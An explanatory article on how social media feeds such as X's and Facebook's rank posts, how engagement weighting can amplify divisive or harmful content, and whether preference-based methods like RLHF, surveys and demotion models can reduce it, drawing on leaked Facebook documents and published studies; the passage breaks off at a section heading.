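# Biased and Inappropriate Content in Recommender Systems, and Whether Preference-Based Fine-Tuning Can Reduce It

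## How feeds are ranked and what preference-based fine-tuning would change

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees. Social media platforms use recommender systems to fill their feeds, and music services, online shops and news sites use them too. Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X order posts mostly by engagement, measured by behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. The software predicts how each user will react to each available post and puts the posts with the strongest predicted reactions near the top.

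People also react to what angers or upsets them, and critics say that feeds therefore favour it. In eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), an explainer on Australia's plan to let users opt out of algorithmic feeds, Steven Roberts of Monash University says that "outrage drives engagement and engagement drives profit". One proposed remedy is adapted from a method used to train chatbots. Developers ask people which of a model's answers they prefer, then train the model to give more answers like those. A platform could likewise ask people which posts they value and which they find harmful, then train or reorder its feed to follow their judgments.

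### From a pool of posts to one screen

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives a simplified description of the design that most large recommenders share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough search narrows the remaining pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model then gives each candidate a ranking score. Many systems finally compare the top items with one another to avoid showing the same topic or source many times in a row.

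X's "For You" feed can be described in unusual detail because the company published much of its code in 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a post on the blog JOPR, traces a single request through the August release. The system gathers a few thousand posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. For each post, a model called Phoenix makes about sixty predictions, such as how likely the user is to like it, reply, copy the link, mute the author, or report it. The system keeps the 50 best posts, checks whether it may show them, and displays 35.

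Turning many predictions into one order takes only arithmetic. The system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight that the platform has chosen and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10 (both numbers are invented). Post A is provocative, and this user has a 5% chance of liking it and a 10% chance of commenting on it. Post B is a pleasant photograph, and the user has a 10% chance of liking it and a 2% chance of commenting on it. Post A scores 0.05 + 1.00 = 1.05 and post B scores 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, so the feed ranks A first, although the user is twice as likely to like B.

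The platform could then ask people to label posts as harmful or harmless, train a classifier to predict the label, and subtract twice the predicted probability of "harmful" from each post's score.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Engagement score | Chance of a "harmful" rating | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| Post B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

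The order reverses. With a penalty weight of 1, A would have stayed ahead by 0.45 to 0.25, and the order changes at a weight of about 1.36. The platform can't use the raters' labels to determine whether the weight should be above or below 1.36. Somebody at the company has to decide how much engagement to give up for a given reduction in harm, and that decision shapes the feed as much as the quality of the labels does.

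Social Media Today reported the actual weights that Truman Dickerson, a Business Insider reporter, found in X's August code. A like counted for 0.5, a repost for 1, a follow for about 4, a reply for about 5 and a copied link for about 20. A block counted for −31, a tap on "not interested" for −43, a mute for −59 and a report for −234. As JOPR explains, the formula multiplies these weights by the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, and it does not count the likes or reports a post has already received. Many readers were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to affect the score. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the viewer will report a post lowers its score by 0.234 points, about as much as a 47% chance of a like would raise it.

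The negative weights already give X's users a crude way to express their preferences. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* made the same point about an earlier version of the formula, which also weighted predicted negative feedback heavily, so users could improve their feeds by marking what they did not want. Platforms retune these numbers often. According to the commentator Mick in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the "not interested" weight had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 by early December 2026. The weight of a like rose to 0.708 over the same months, so the penalty fell relative to a like, from about 86 times its weight to about 79 times.

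X then adjusts the summed score in several ways. It multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75 and lowers the score of each further post by the same author, to 62.5% for the second and eventually to 25%. A post whose predicted negatives outweigh its positives, as post A's do after the penalty, drops into a narrow band below every other post. Finally, rule-based filters show the post, hide it behind a warning, or drop it, regardless of its score. Posts by strangers face 26 more of these checks than posts by accounts the user follows, since mistakenly removing a post does less harm when the user never asked for it.

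### Bias and inappropriate content

Critics use "bias" to mean at least three different faults in a feed, and fixing one may not improve the others.

Political skew means that the feed favours one side's posts, or gives one side's supporters a worse selection. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026), published by the technology site Engadget, reports one such finding. A skew could arise without anyone writing it into the code. *X's algorithm source code drops* (PPC Land, January 2026) reports that, according to X's documentation, the company removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and left the ranking to a model that learns from past engagement. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann argues that such a model is enough to produce a skew, because populist and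 right-wing accounts draw a disproportionate share of replies and reposts with insults and emotional material, and a model that learns from replies and reposts will promote them. This is an expert's reading of a release that lacked both the weights and the training data, and it does not establish how large the skew is.

Unequal exposure means that social groups differ in what they are shown or in how many people see their content. A job recommender may show some openings mainly to men, and a feed may give less reach to creators from a minority. Measurements of user satisfaction can also be biased between groups. Stray and colleagues give the example of a system that treats time on a page as a sign of satisfaction. If older users read more slowly, the system will overestimate how satisfied they are.

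Popularity bias favours items that are already popular. These items have more recorded reactions, so the system can predict reactions to them with more confidence. It then shows them more often and collects still more reactions. X's code can counter this slightly by lifting a post with fewer than 1,000 impressions, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth place in a feed.

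"Inappropriate content" is just as loose a term. Some posts are illegal, though what is illegal depends on the country. For example, X's August code included a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that keeps certain posts out of recommendations, with the relevant statute quoted above the filter. Many more posts are legal but break the platform's own rules on, say, nudity or harassment. In both groups, someone can in principle judge a post by looking at it, although people disagree about where to draw the lines.

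Other material is lawful and breaks no rule, but does harm through repetition. One dieting video is harmless to most people, but dozens a day can harm someone with an eating disorder. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform that can infer the disorder should override that person's expressed wish to see such videos. Research by the men's health charity Movember, cited by eNCA, describes young men's feeds moving from posts about sport and working out to violent and extreme material, whether or not the men wanted it. Classifiers and human raters that judge posts one at a time will miss much of this harm because it comes from the sequence.

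### What people do and what they say they want

Training a feed on preferences requires deciding what counts as evidence of a preference. Economists distinguish revealed preference, which an observer infers from people's choices, from stated preference, which people report when asked. Engagement ranking relies almost entirely on revealed preference. For example, if a user watches a video to the end, the system treats that as evidence that the user wanted it.

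People's choices often don't reveal what they prefer. People act on impulse, choose without knowing the alternatives, and settle for what is in front of them. When asked later, they also say they watched more television than they think was good for them. Survey answers have faults too, because they change with the wording of the question and respondents like to look respectable. People also don't always oppose personalised recommendations when asked about them. eNCA cites a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries in which only one in five said they would switch them off if they could.

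Platforms get behavioural data free and in enormous quantities, but they can survey only a small fraction of their users, and only so often. Paid raters can label posts to order, but they are expensive, they disagree with each other, and they may differ from the people who use the feed. Companies therefore often ask a few users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict the answer from behaviour, and apply the predictions to everybody. Stray and colleagues describe this method as common in industry but little discussed. They warn that a predicted survey answer is still a proxy, and that the platform has to keep checking it against real answers.

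### How language models learn from preferences

The established method of preference-based fine-tuning for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a model that can already write, here called the reference model. The model produces two answers to each prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers like this approach because choosing between two answers is easier than scoring each out of ten. Two raters may disagree on whether an answer deserves a 6 or an 8 but still agree that it is better than the other.

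The next step turns thousands of such choices into a number for each answer. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry formula, from the statistics of paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns the answer's score, r. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, by minimising the average of −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer) over all the pairs.

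The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. A reward model trained on pairs can therefore rank answers, but it has no cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable ones. Anyone who wants to use it to block content has to set that cutoff by other means.

In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. Pushed too far, this goes wrong. The reward model is an estimate from a limited number of judgments, and a model that pursues its score hard enough will find answers that it overrates. The training objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

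maximise: average r − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over the answers the new model gives, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability for each answer and the reference model's. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the reference model rarely gave. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

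The best possible new model gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(r/β). Suppose there are only two answers, the reference model picks each half the time, and their rewards differ by 1. The new model then picks the higher-reward answer 73% of the time when β is 1, 88% when β is 0.5, and more than 99.9% when β is 0.1. Because a low β makes the model follow the reward so closely, it makes sense only for developers who trust their reward model.

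Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one, using the reference model's probabilities as the baseline.

### What changes when the output is a feed

X's ranker is now a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, and X describes it as based on Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The preference-based fine-tuning used for chatbots still doesn't fully carry over, because a ranker can only pick from posts that already exist. If every candidate post on a subject is hostile, even a very well-trained ranker can only show the least hostile one or switch to another subject. The ranking also affects what people post, because they write for the feed. Mick reports that X now labels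 posts that fish for replies, and that a labeled post is meant to lose the points it would earn for predicted replies.

The feedback also differs. A chatbot's raters compare two answers to the same prompt with some care, whereas a feed's data mostly records what users paused on while scrolling. Those users are rarely asked to compare two posts. A developer who wants paired comparisons has to hire raters, survey users, or construct the pairs from behaviour. Constructing them from behaviour brings back the revealed preferences that the fine-tuning was supposed to correct.

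The hardest difference to handle is that users want different things. Suppose 60% of people prefer post A to post B and 40% prefer B. A single reward model for everyone will score A about 0.4 higher than B, and a feed sorted by that score will put A first for everyone, including the 40% who prefer B. That may be tolerable for questions of fact, but for football, politics or jokes it defeats the purpose of a personal feed. The reward therefore has to depend on the user as well as the post, and there is much less data about each user than about the whole population. Some preferences also concern other people's feeds. For example, a user who flags a post as false usually wants everyone to see less of it.

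These difficulties help to explain why much of what people call "training the feed on preferences" involves no fine-tuning. Preference-based fine-tuning changes the ranking model's own weights, which are the millions or billions of numbers it learns in training, not the few dozen action weights in the scoring formula. After fine-tuning, the model responds differently even to posts that nobody has labelled, so errors from misleading labels spread to those posts too.

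Re-ranking reorders, removes or adds items after the model has run, without changing the model itself. A developer can switch it off quickly and test it without access to the platform's training system, but it can only work with the items that the ranker and candidate search deliver, plus any the developer adds. Filtering applies a rule that admits or blocks a post regardless of engagement. The penalty in the worked example is a demotion, which is neither fine-tuning nor filtering. It changes only post A's place in the order, so the post remains available and the predictions for likes and comments stay the same. A report that a platform "used human feedback to reduce harmful content" could describe any of these methods, which differ in how much they can achieve and who can carry them out.

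### Where the proposal came from

In 2019, *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, by Vendrov and Nixon, introduced a wider audience to the idea of treating feeds as an alignment problem, meaning a problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want. They wrote for the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways to do good, and chose feeds mainly because the work might also help align far more capable AI. They argued that feeds are optimized for numbers that are easy to measure but "only weakly correlated with what users care about", and that a better feed would aim at what users would want if they had more information and more time to think. They imagined a monthly summary of how a user's time had been divided between politics, sport and entertainment, with a control for setting the split the user would like. They also imagined a system that users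 could tell about their long-term goals in ordinary language.

Their estimate of the stakes shows how speculative the argument was. They put use of Facebook, YouTube and Netflix at about 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million person-years every year, and guessed that better alignment would improve that time by 1%, a gain of a million years of healthy life annually. Vendrov expressed very low confidence that the essay's numbers meant anything. The essay is stronger on risks. A company that learns how to reduce anger also learns how to increase it, and a feed that suppresses anger in general will suppress justified anger, such as anger at a government that failed to prepare for a hurricane.

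A commenter challenged the essay's premise that recommenders harm relationships, reduce cognitive capacity and radicalise people. Of the four links offered as evidence, two led to news articles, one to a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and one to a paper on phones, whose findings could as easily be blamed on email. The commenter argued that unless someone has shown a specific problem, nobody can tell whether a given change to the feed will help or hurt. Vendrov conceded the point about evidence, and an October 2021 update to the essay calls the evidence of concrete harm "quite weak and speculative".

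Vendrov still held that some changes, such as optimising for users' considered judgment in hindsight, would be good whether or not feeds do harm now. The commenter replied that this change could fail in three ways. A platform might collect all the considered judgments it can afford and train a reward model on them, only for the model to give a high score to something terrible that no rater ever saw. The raters might be unrepresentative, so that the feed loses mindless fun and the people who came for it. Or people might be bad at such judgments and reject everything that seems unvirtuous, leaving a feed so dull that they stop opening it. RLHF's penalty for straying from the reference model offers some protection against the reward model's errors on content that raters never saw, but none against unrepresentative raters or poor judgment.

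The evidence supported the commenter's caution reasonably well for some years. Stray and colleagues reviewed the research on polarization and called it mixed. In one study, paying Americans to leave social media for several weeks slightly reduced their polarization on political issues. In a similar study in Bosnia and Herzegovina, a measure of hostility between ethnic groups rose among people who stayed away. Both studies compared using a platform with not using it, so neither isolates the effect of ranking. Isolating that effect requires an experiment that changes only the order of the posts, as later work on Twitter did.

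A more practical version of the proposal followed in 2020, in *What are you optimizing for?* by Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell. They looked at what companies had already done to correct their recommenders and found a recurring procedure. Designers identify a problem, such as clickbait, have people label examples of it, and train a classifier on the labels. They then use the classifier to change how much of that material the system shows. Companies had first tried simpler remedies for clickbait, such as measuring how long readers stayed on a page after clicking, but classifiers trained on human labels worked better.

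The classifier can be used at several points, which correspond only roughly to the distinction between fine-tuning, re-ranking and filtering. Engineers can add its output to the ranking model's training objective, which changes the model itself. They can also apply it as the feed is served, to remove posts or move them down. Or the company can use the classifier only to measure clickbait, and favor launching product changes that reduce the measured amount. In that case, human judgments influence the feed through management decisions, so an outsider could not detect their influence by inspecting the code.

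Stray and colleagues criticise this practice because it deals with problems one at a time, usually after they have spread. A fix can also create a new problem that is harder to measure. For example, a feed ranked for time in the app instead of clicks may show less clickbait but hold people longer than they would like. The practice also favours the problems that designers and their friends happen to notice. Models that detect "toxic" language have misread posts in ways that differ by race and gender, so a tool against one kind of inappropriate content can add to the unequal exposure of groups. Stray and colleagues recommend involving the people affected much earlier. Their best example is a food donation service where drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of their own preferences. The models then voted on how to allocate deliveries, and the participants thought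 the outcome was fairer than before. Involving stakeholders in this way is much harder for a platform with a billion users than for a service of that size.

The 2019 and 2020 proposals are more closely connected than their original bylines suggested. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the paper, lists Vendrov and Nixon as authors and explains in a footnote that their employer had kept their names off earlier versions. Both versions leave open how Facebook's changes to several of its recommenders in 2017 and 2018 turned out, as the company had published nothing about the results. The changes were meant to promote "meaningful social interactions", which Facebook treated as a proxy for users' well-being, and were probably the largest attempt at the time to build a human value into a feed.

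## Facebook's model of posts that users called "bad for the world"

Facebook did not publish the results of its 2018 change, but its staff studied them closely. Their notes became public in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed a large set of internal documents to Congress and the US securities regulator. According to the notes, the new formula soon began to reward anger, and Facebook spent more than two years adjusting it. In 2020 a team at the company came closer to training on preferences by asking users which posts were bad for the world and training a model to predict their answers.

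### What counted as a meaningful interaction

Likes, comments and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017, and people had been posting less about their own lives for years. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passively watched video, citing research on well-being. He predicted that people would spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found from internal memos that Facebook also made the change because staff feared that users who interacted less would eventually leave.

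Facebook built the new metric, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, in just over a month. Metz describes in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* how staff chose the numbers. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback was meaningful to give and receive. They also used results from experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write in response.

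At launch, a like earned 1 point. An emoji reaction, or a reshare with no added text, earned 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30, and a comment needed only about five words to qualify. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor based on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The weights did not distinguish hostile comments from friendly ones, so a five-word insult from a stranger earned 9 points (30 × 0.3), compared with a base value of 1 for a like.

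The survey could not have caught this because, as Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society pointed out to Metz, Facebook apparently did not ask people about the posts themselves or what the comments said. It asked them about feedback on their own posts, then used their answers to decide what readers would see. Facebook also gave limited weight to some of those answers. Many people put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few words attached earned the full 30 points.

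For about a year, MSI succeeded in getting people to interact more, and it also helped the number of daily users during 2018. Internal accounts differ on how it affected the time people spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, but according to a 2019 note quoted by Metz, people spent more time looking at their feeds. By early 2019, the ranking team had concluded that MSI no longer helped increase sessions, the number of times people open Facebook.

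There was less evidence of an effect on well-being. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review by researchers and platform staff, cites a Facebook survey of 100,000 people. The survey found no difference in general well-being between users of the new ranking and a group that Facebook had kept off it for six months. In another 2018 test, the share of users who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. Effects this small do not rule out a benefit, but they give little support to Zuckerberg's stated reason for the change.

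### What the points rewarded

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. That November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of other popular publishers. Political parties noticed this pattern too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had increased the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%.

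Much of this testimony comes from people with an interest in the outcome. BuzzFeed wanted its traffic back, and a political party that runs negative campaigns has reason to blame the algorithm for them. Facebook's own experiments are better evidence. One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. Early tests showed that weakening this part for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

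Staff then proposed extending the change to all posts. One reason, given in an undated staff plan for countries at risk of violence, was that the classifier missed a lot of political content in many of those countries. Zuckerberg was open to testing this wider fix to MSI, but Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, recorded this condition after a briefing: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The plan for at-risk countries also listed MSI and sessions among the "core growth metrics" for judging the experiment.

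The weights on emoji reactions took even longer to fix. Merrill and Oremus (2021) trace their history through the documents in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. Each emoji reaction counted as much as five likes in 2017 and four in 2018, although a staff member had warned early on that this might favour controversial posts. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. A proposal to give different emotions different weights failed that year because, as one employee put it, "the voice of caution won out". Some staff argued that anger can be useful, for example in protests against corrupt governments.

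The signal was even less reliable because users could tap the angry face to show dislike, as Zuckerberg had once suggested in a public reply. The formula counted those taps as a reason to show more of the content, even though the users wanted less of it.

In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of all emoji reactions to 1.5 times that of a like, and that September it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity didn't change. That steady activity is less surprising given how rarely people used the angry reaction. They clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. At a weight of 1.5, the angry reaction supplied less than 1% of the ranking points from these three actions.

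In a memo defending MSI, Facebook said that research on well-being had driven the change. It conceded that users were now more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views, but added that hate speech was down to about 0.05% on the platform. That figure is not an answer to the researchers' main complaint, which was about a much wider range of divisive and misleading posts.

### From a survey question to a demotion

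In the 2020 experiment, Facebook asked people what they valued, whereas with MSI it had inferred this from their behavior. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported the experiment in the New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, based on an internal summary that engineers and data scientists had posted that November.

Facebook first asked users whether certain posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to answer "bad" for posts that many people had seen. Another internal analysis, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found this pattern especially among the top 1–2% of posts by reach.

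The team then trained a model to predict the answer for posts that nobody had rated. Its output, "P(Bad for the World)", was the probability that a user would rate a post as bad for the world, according to The Information. The model is much like a reward model with the sign reversed, but Facebook used it to demote posts, and Roose and colleagues do not mention retraining the ranker.

In early tests, the demotion made objectionable posts less visible. According to the internal summary, the results were "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team's second version demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. More objectionable content stayed in people's feeds than under the first version, but neither sessions nor time spent fell. Facebook approved the second version.

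Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the effect on time spent is never the only reason for a change to the News Feed, and that the people who had talked to the Times had no authority to make decisions. His first statement is compatible with the internal summary, since an effect on sessions can be decisive without being the only consideration. Roose and colleagues give no figures for the fall in sessions or the reduction in objectionable posts, so readers cannot calculate from their report how much harm Facebook accepted for each visit it kept.

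Facebook chose the question that users answered about posts. Internal documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues describe the question as "meant to support demotion models that would reduce unwanted negative experiences". Former employees have claimed that the company picked it because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. A platform can test wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. If the former employees are right, users' answers served partly to legitimize a policy that Facebook already wanted.

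Even a good prediction has little effect if the resulting demotion is too weak. Merrill and Oremus describe demotions that cut a post's score in half. The average post scored a few hundred, so halving its score usually moved it well down the feed. In 2019, however, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion, so those posts stayed at the top even after their scores were halved. One employee wrote of the "scary thought" that civic demotions were "not working."

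Political objections could also limit a demotion. Facebook staff had built a classifier for "hate bait", posts that break no rule but provoke many hateful comments. Two people told the Times that the company restricted it to groups after its policy team found that applying it to pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, disputed that account and said that using the classifier on pages could punish publishers for their followers' comments and let opponents get a page demoted by spamming it with abuse. The classifier does have that weakness, whatever Facebook's motive was, because anyone can write a hateful comment under someone else's post.

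In other internal documents, published by Gizmodo, Facebook staff warned that restrictions and demotions fell disproportionately on content discussing Palestine. The warning was about Facebook's demotions in general, so it does not show that the "bad for the world" model had this bias. But a model trained on majority opinion could plausibly acquire it if most raters dislike a subject that matters a great deal to a minority.

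### Why a better feed can lose visits

Part of the explanation is that the post that replaces a demoted one usually has a lower engagement score, since the ranker had placed it further down. How much the feed's total engagement score falls depends on the size of the penalty.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model flags 100 posts, and that their leads over their replacements in engagement score are spread evenly between 0 and 10 points. A penalty of 8 points displaces the 80 posts with leads below 8. Their average lead is 4 points, so the feed loses 320 points. If the model instead flags 150 posts with leads spread the same way, a penalty of 4 points displaces 60 posts with an average lead of 2, and the feed loses 120 points.

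| Posts flagged | Penalty | Posts displaced | Average loss per displaced post | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| 150 | 4 | 60 | 2 | 120 |

The wider, gentler demotion displaces three-quarters as many posts as the narrower, harsher one but causes only three-eighths of the loss. A small penalty removes only posts that scored slightly higher than their replacements, while a large one also removes the posts that users would have reacted to most. This fits the direction of Facebook's two results, though Facebook's actual scores may have been distributed very differently.

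Sessions fell in the first test, so the demotion seems to have removed something that brought people to the app. A drop in engagement alone would not have shown this, because people can react to fewer posts and still come back. The wording of the question suggests that the demotion may have removed posts people enjoyed, or whose comment arguments they wanted to follow, even though they thought the posts were bad for the world. Several participants told Cunningham and colleagues that they often see significant differences between the answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?".

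When Facebook takes a misleading post out of a user's feed, the user loses something interesting, and that loss can show up in the user's sessions. Much of the benefit goes to other people, such as neighbours who don't hear the false story repeated. A test that compares the sessions of two groups of users will therefore measure the loss but miss most of that benefit.

Prediction errors increase the loss of engagement. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions of survey answers typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explain only about 4% of the variation. Facebook's model may have been more accurate, but with a correlation of 0.2, a strong demotion would affect many posts that the viewer didn't object to, reducing engagement with no benefit to the viewer.

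### When quality pays for itself

Cunningham and colleagues report some evidence that such losses can be temporary. Their review grew out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute. They distinguish engagement from retention, which is whether users keep coming back. Sessions and daily active users both measure retention.

They accept that engagement ranking is good for retention, as *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) had argued. From 2016, Twitter kept one group of users on a mostly chronological feed, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. In experiments around the 2020 US election, similar feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. In all these comparisons, however, the normal feed used measures of quality as well as predicted engagement. The comparisons therefore show that a platform's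 full ranking system beats a mostly chronological feed, but not whether engagement alone would do as well.

Facebook tested that more directly by removing many of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than everyone else. The terms against clickbait and "ad farms" (pages that exist mainly to carry advertising) had the biggest impact. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it demoted videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above that of a comparison group.

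In both cases, a short test would have been misleading. Platforms typically run the experiments that decide a launch for one or two weeks, so they may reject changes that would have made up for their early losses within a year. Facebook's first "bad for the world" demotion could have been one of these, or it could equally have kept losing visits. Roose and colleagues do not report a long-term test that would show which.

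This evidence is suggestive but thin. The Facebook figures come from a leaked document and a journalist's book, and the YouTube figures come from an insider's account quoted in another book. Cunningham and colleagues give no margins of error for any of them. The result may also be specific to clickbait and ad farms, which disappoint the people who click on them. Users have a selfish reason to prefer a feed without such content, but less reason to prefer one without posts that they enjoy and also consider bad for others.

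The evidence that surveys raise retention is even weaker. The review's abstract says that asking users what they want to see can increase retention, but the body says only that several platforms had at least one survey model that correlated with long-term retention, and that other surveys did not. It adds, "We do not know of any clear public evidence" on this point. Most of the review's authors worked in or with the industry, so they may well have seen private results that justify more confidence, but outsiders cannot check those results.

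In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to the survey question "Is this post worth your time?" reduced views of misinformation by 12%. Facebook also trained a model on light negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in a post's corner. Using that model in ranking cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10% and raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3%.

Writers with long experience of large platforms argue in Lawfare that companies already have good reason to look beyond engagement, because a platform must keep its environment healthy to last. Facebook's experience with clickbait supports this view. Zuckerberg's condition on downstream MSI fits it less well, because the company had evidence of less misinformation and still put an interaction metric first. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends designing recommenders for long-term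 user value and rejects the idea that a chronological feed is the only alternative to today's feeds.

### What Meta demotes now

Meta, Facebook's parent company, still uses surveys in ranking. *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (Gupta, 2021) announced an expansion of the "worth your time" surveys, which had begun in 2019. A July 2020 update to *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) describes how Facebook had also started to combine surveys with hides and reports to predict which posts people would not want to see. The update notes that people differ in what they find inappropriate. These predictions concern what the individual viewer would want, whereas the "bad for the world" question asked users to judge a post's effect on everyone.

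Surveys also reach people who never change a setting. According to a 2021 internal document quoted in a Massachusetts lawsuit against Meta, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, while 35% left it on when hiding was the default. A feed that relies on users to adjust its controls will therefore collect preferences from only a small and probably unusual minority.

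Meta's *Reducing the distribution of problematic content*, updated in April 2025, lists some of the material the company demotes. In response to user feedback, Meta demotes clickbait, engagement bait, links to slow, broken or ad-covered websites, and comments that people paste repeatedly. It also demotes unoriginal content, misinformation, videos that abuse the format, and content from creators who repeatedly break its rules. Meta gives no weights or thresholds, and none of these categories corresponds directly to "bad for the world". Much of the listed content wastes the reader's own time, and the evidence for a gain in retention is also strongest for that kind of content.

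In 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher because they were predicted to attract comments and shares, which was part of what staff had wanted the year before. *What on social media is bad for the world?*, which reports repeated surveys of US adults, found that fewer Facebook users encountered content they considered bad for the world in early 2024 than a year earlier. Facebook's rate was still higher than that of any other platform except X. The report suggests that Meta's demotion of political posts may have contributed to the decline, but a survey of this kind cannot separate that effect from changes in the news or in who uses Facebook.

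Demoting a whole subject also demotes good work on it. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 5 million posts by 40 news organisations and concluded that Facebook's changes had made news less visible. Users who wanted less abuse in political posts may still have wanted to see as much news as before.

Meta's newest survey model is trained on answers to a question with less potential for conflict. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which randomly chosen viewers of Reels, Facebook's short videos, rate how well a video matches their interests on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers reduced the answers to two classes and trained a small model to predict them, using the main ranker's existing predictions as part of its input. The final scoring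 formula uses the small model's output to give a modest boost to videos that are expected to interest the viewer and to demote those that are not.

Meta also uses the small model's predictions as training labels for some of the models that fetch candidate videos. This is much closer to preference-based fine-tuning than the 2020 demotion was, because predictions of people's stated preferences now change another model's weights. Training the fetching models this way can also bring in videos that a re-ranker would never have received.

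In tests with more than 10 million users, the share of high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention, without giving a figure. Violations of its content rules fell by only 0.34%. The survey asked viewers about their own interests, so improving its ratings also supported the company's growth targets, but the answers provided little signal for demoting a harmful video that the viewer found interesting.

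## Twitter's feed re-ranked by what users said they wanted

Meta asked Reels viewers whether a video matched their interests, and ranking by their answers did little to reduce content that broke Meta's rules. Surveys may help more with political posts, because people often react to posts they would rather not see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this on Twitter in February 2023. They compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one, then used participants' answers to build a third feed.

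### Two feeds for the same person

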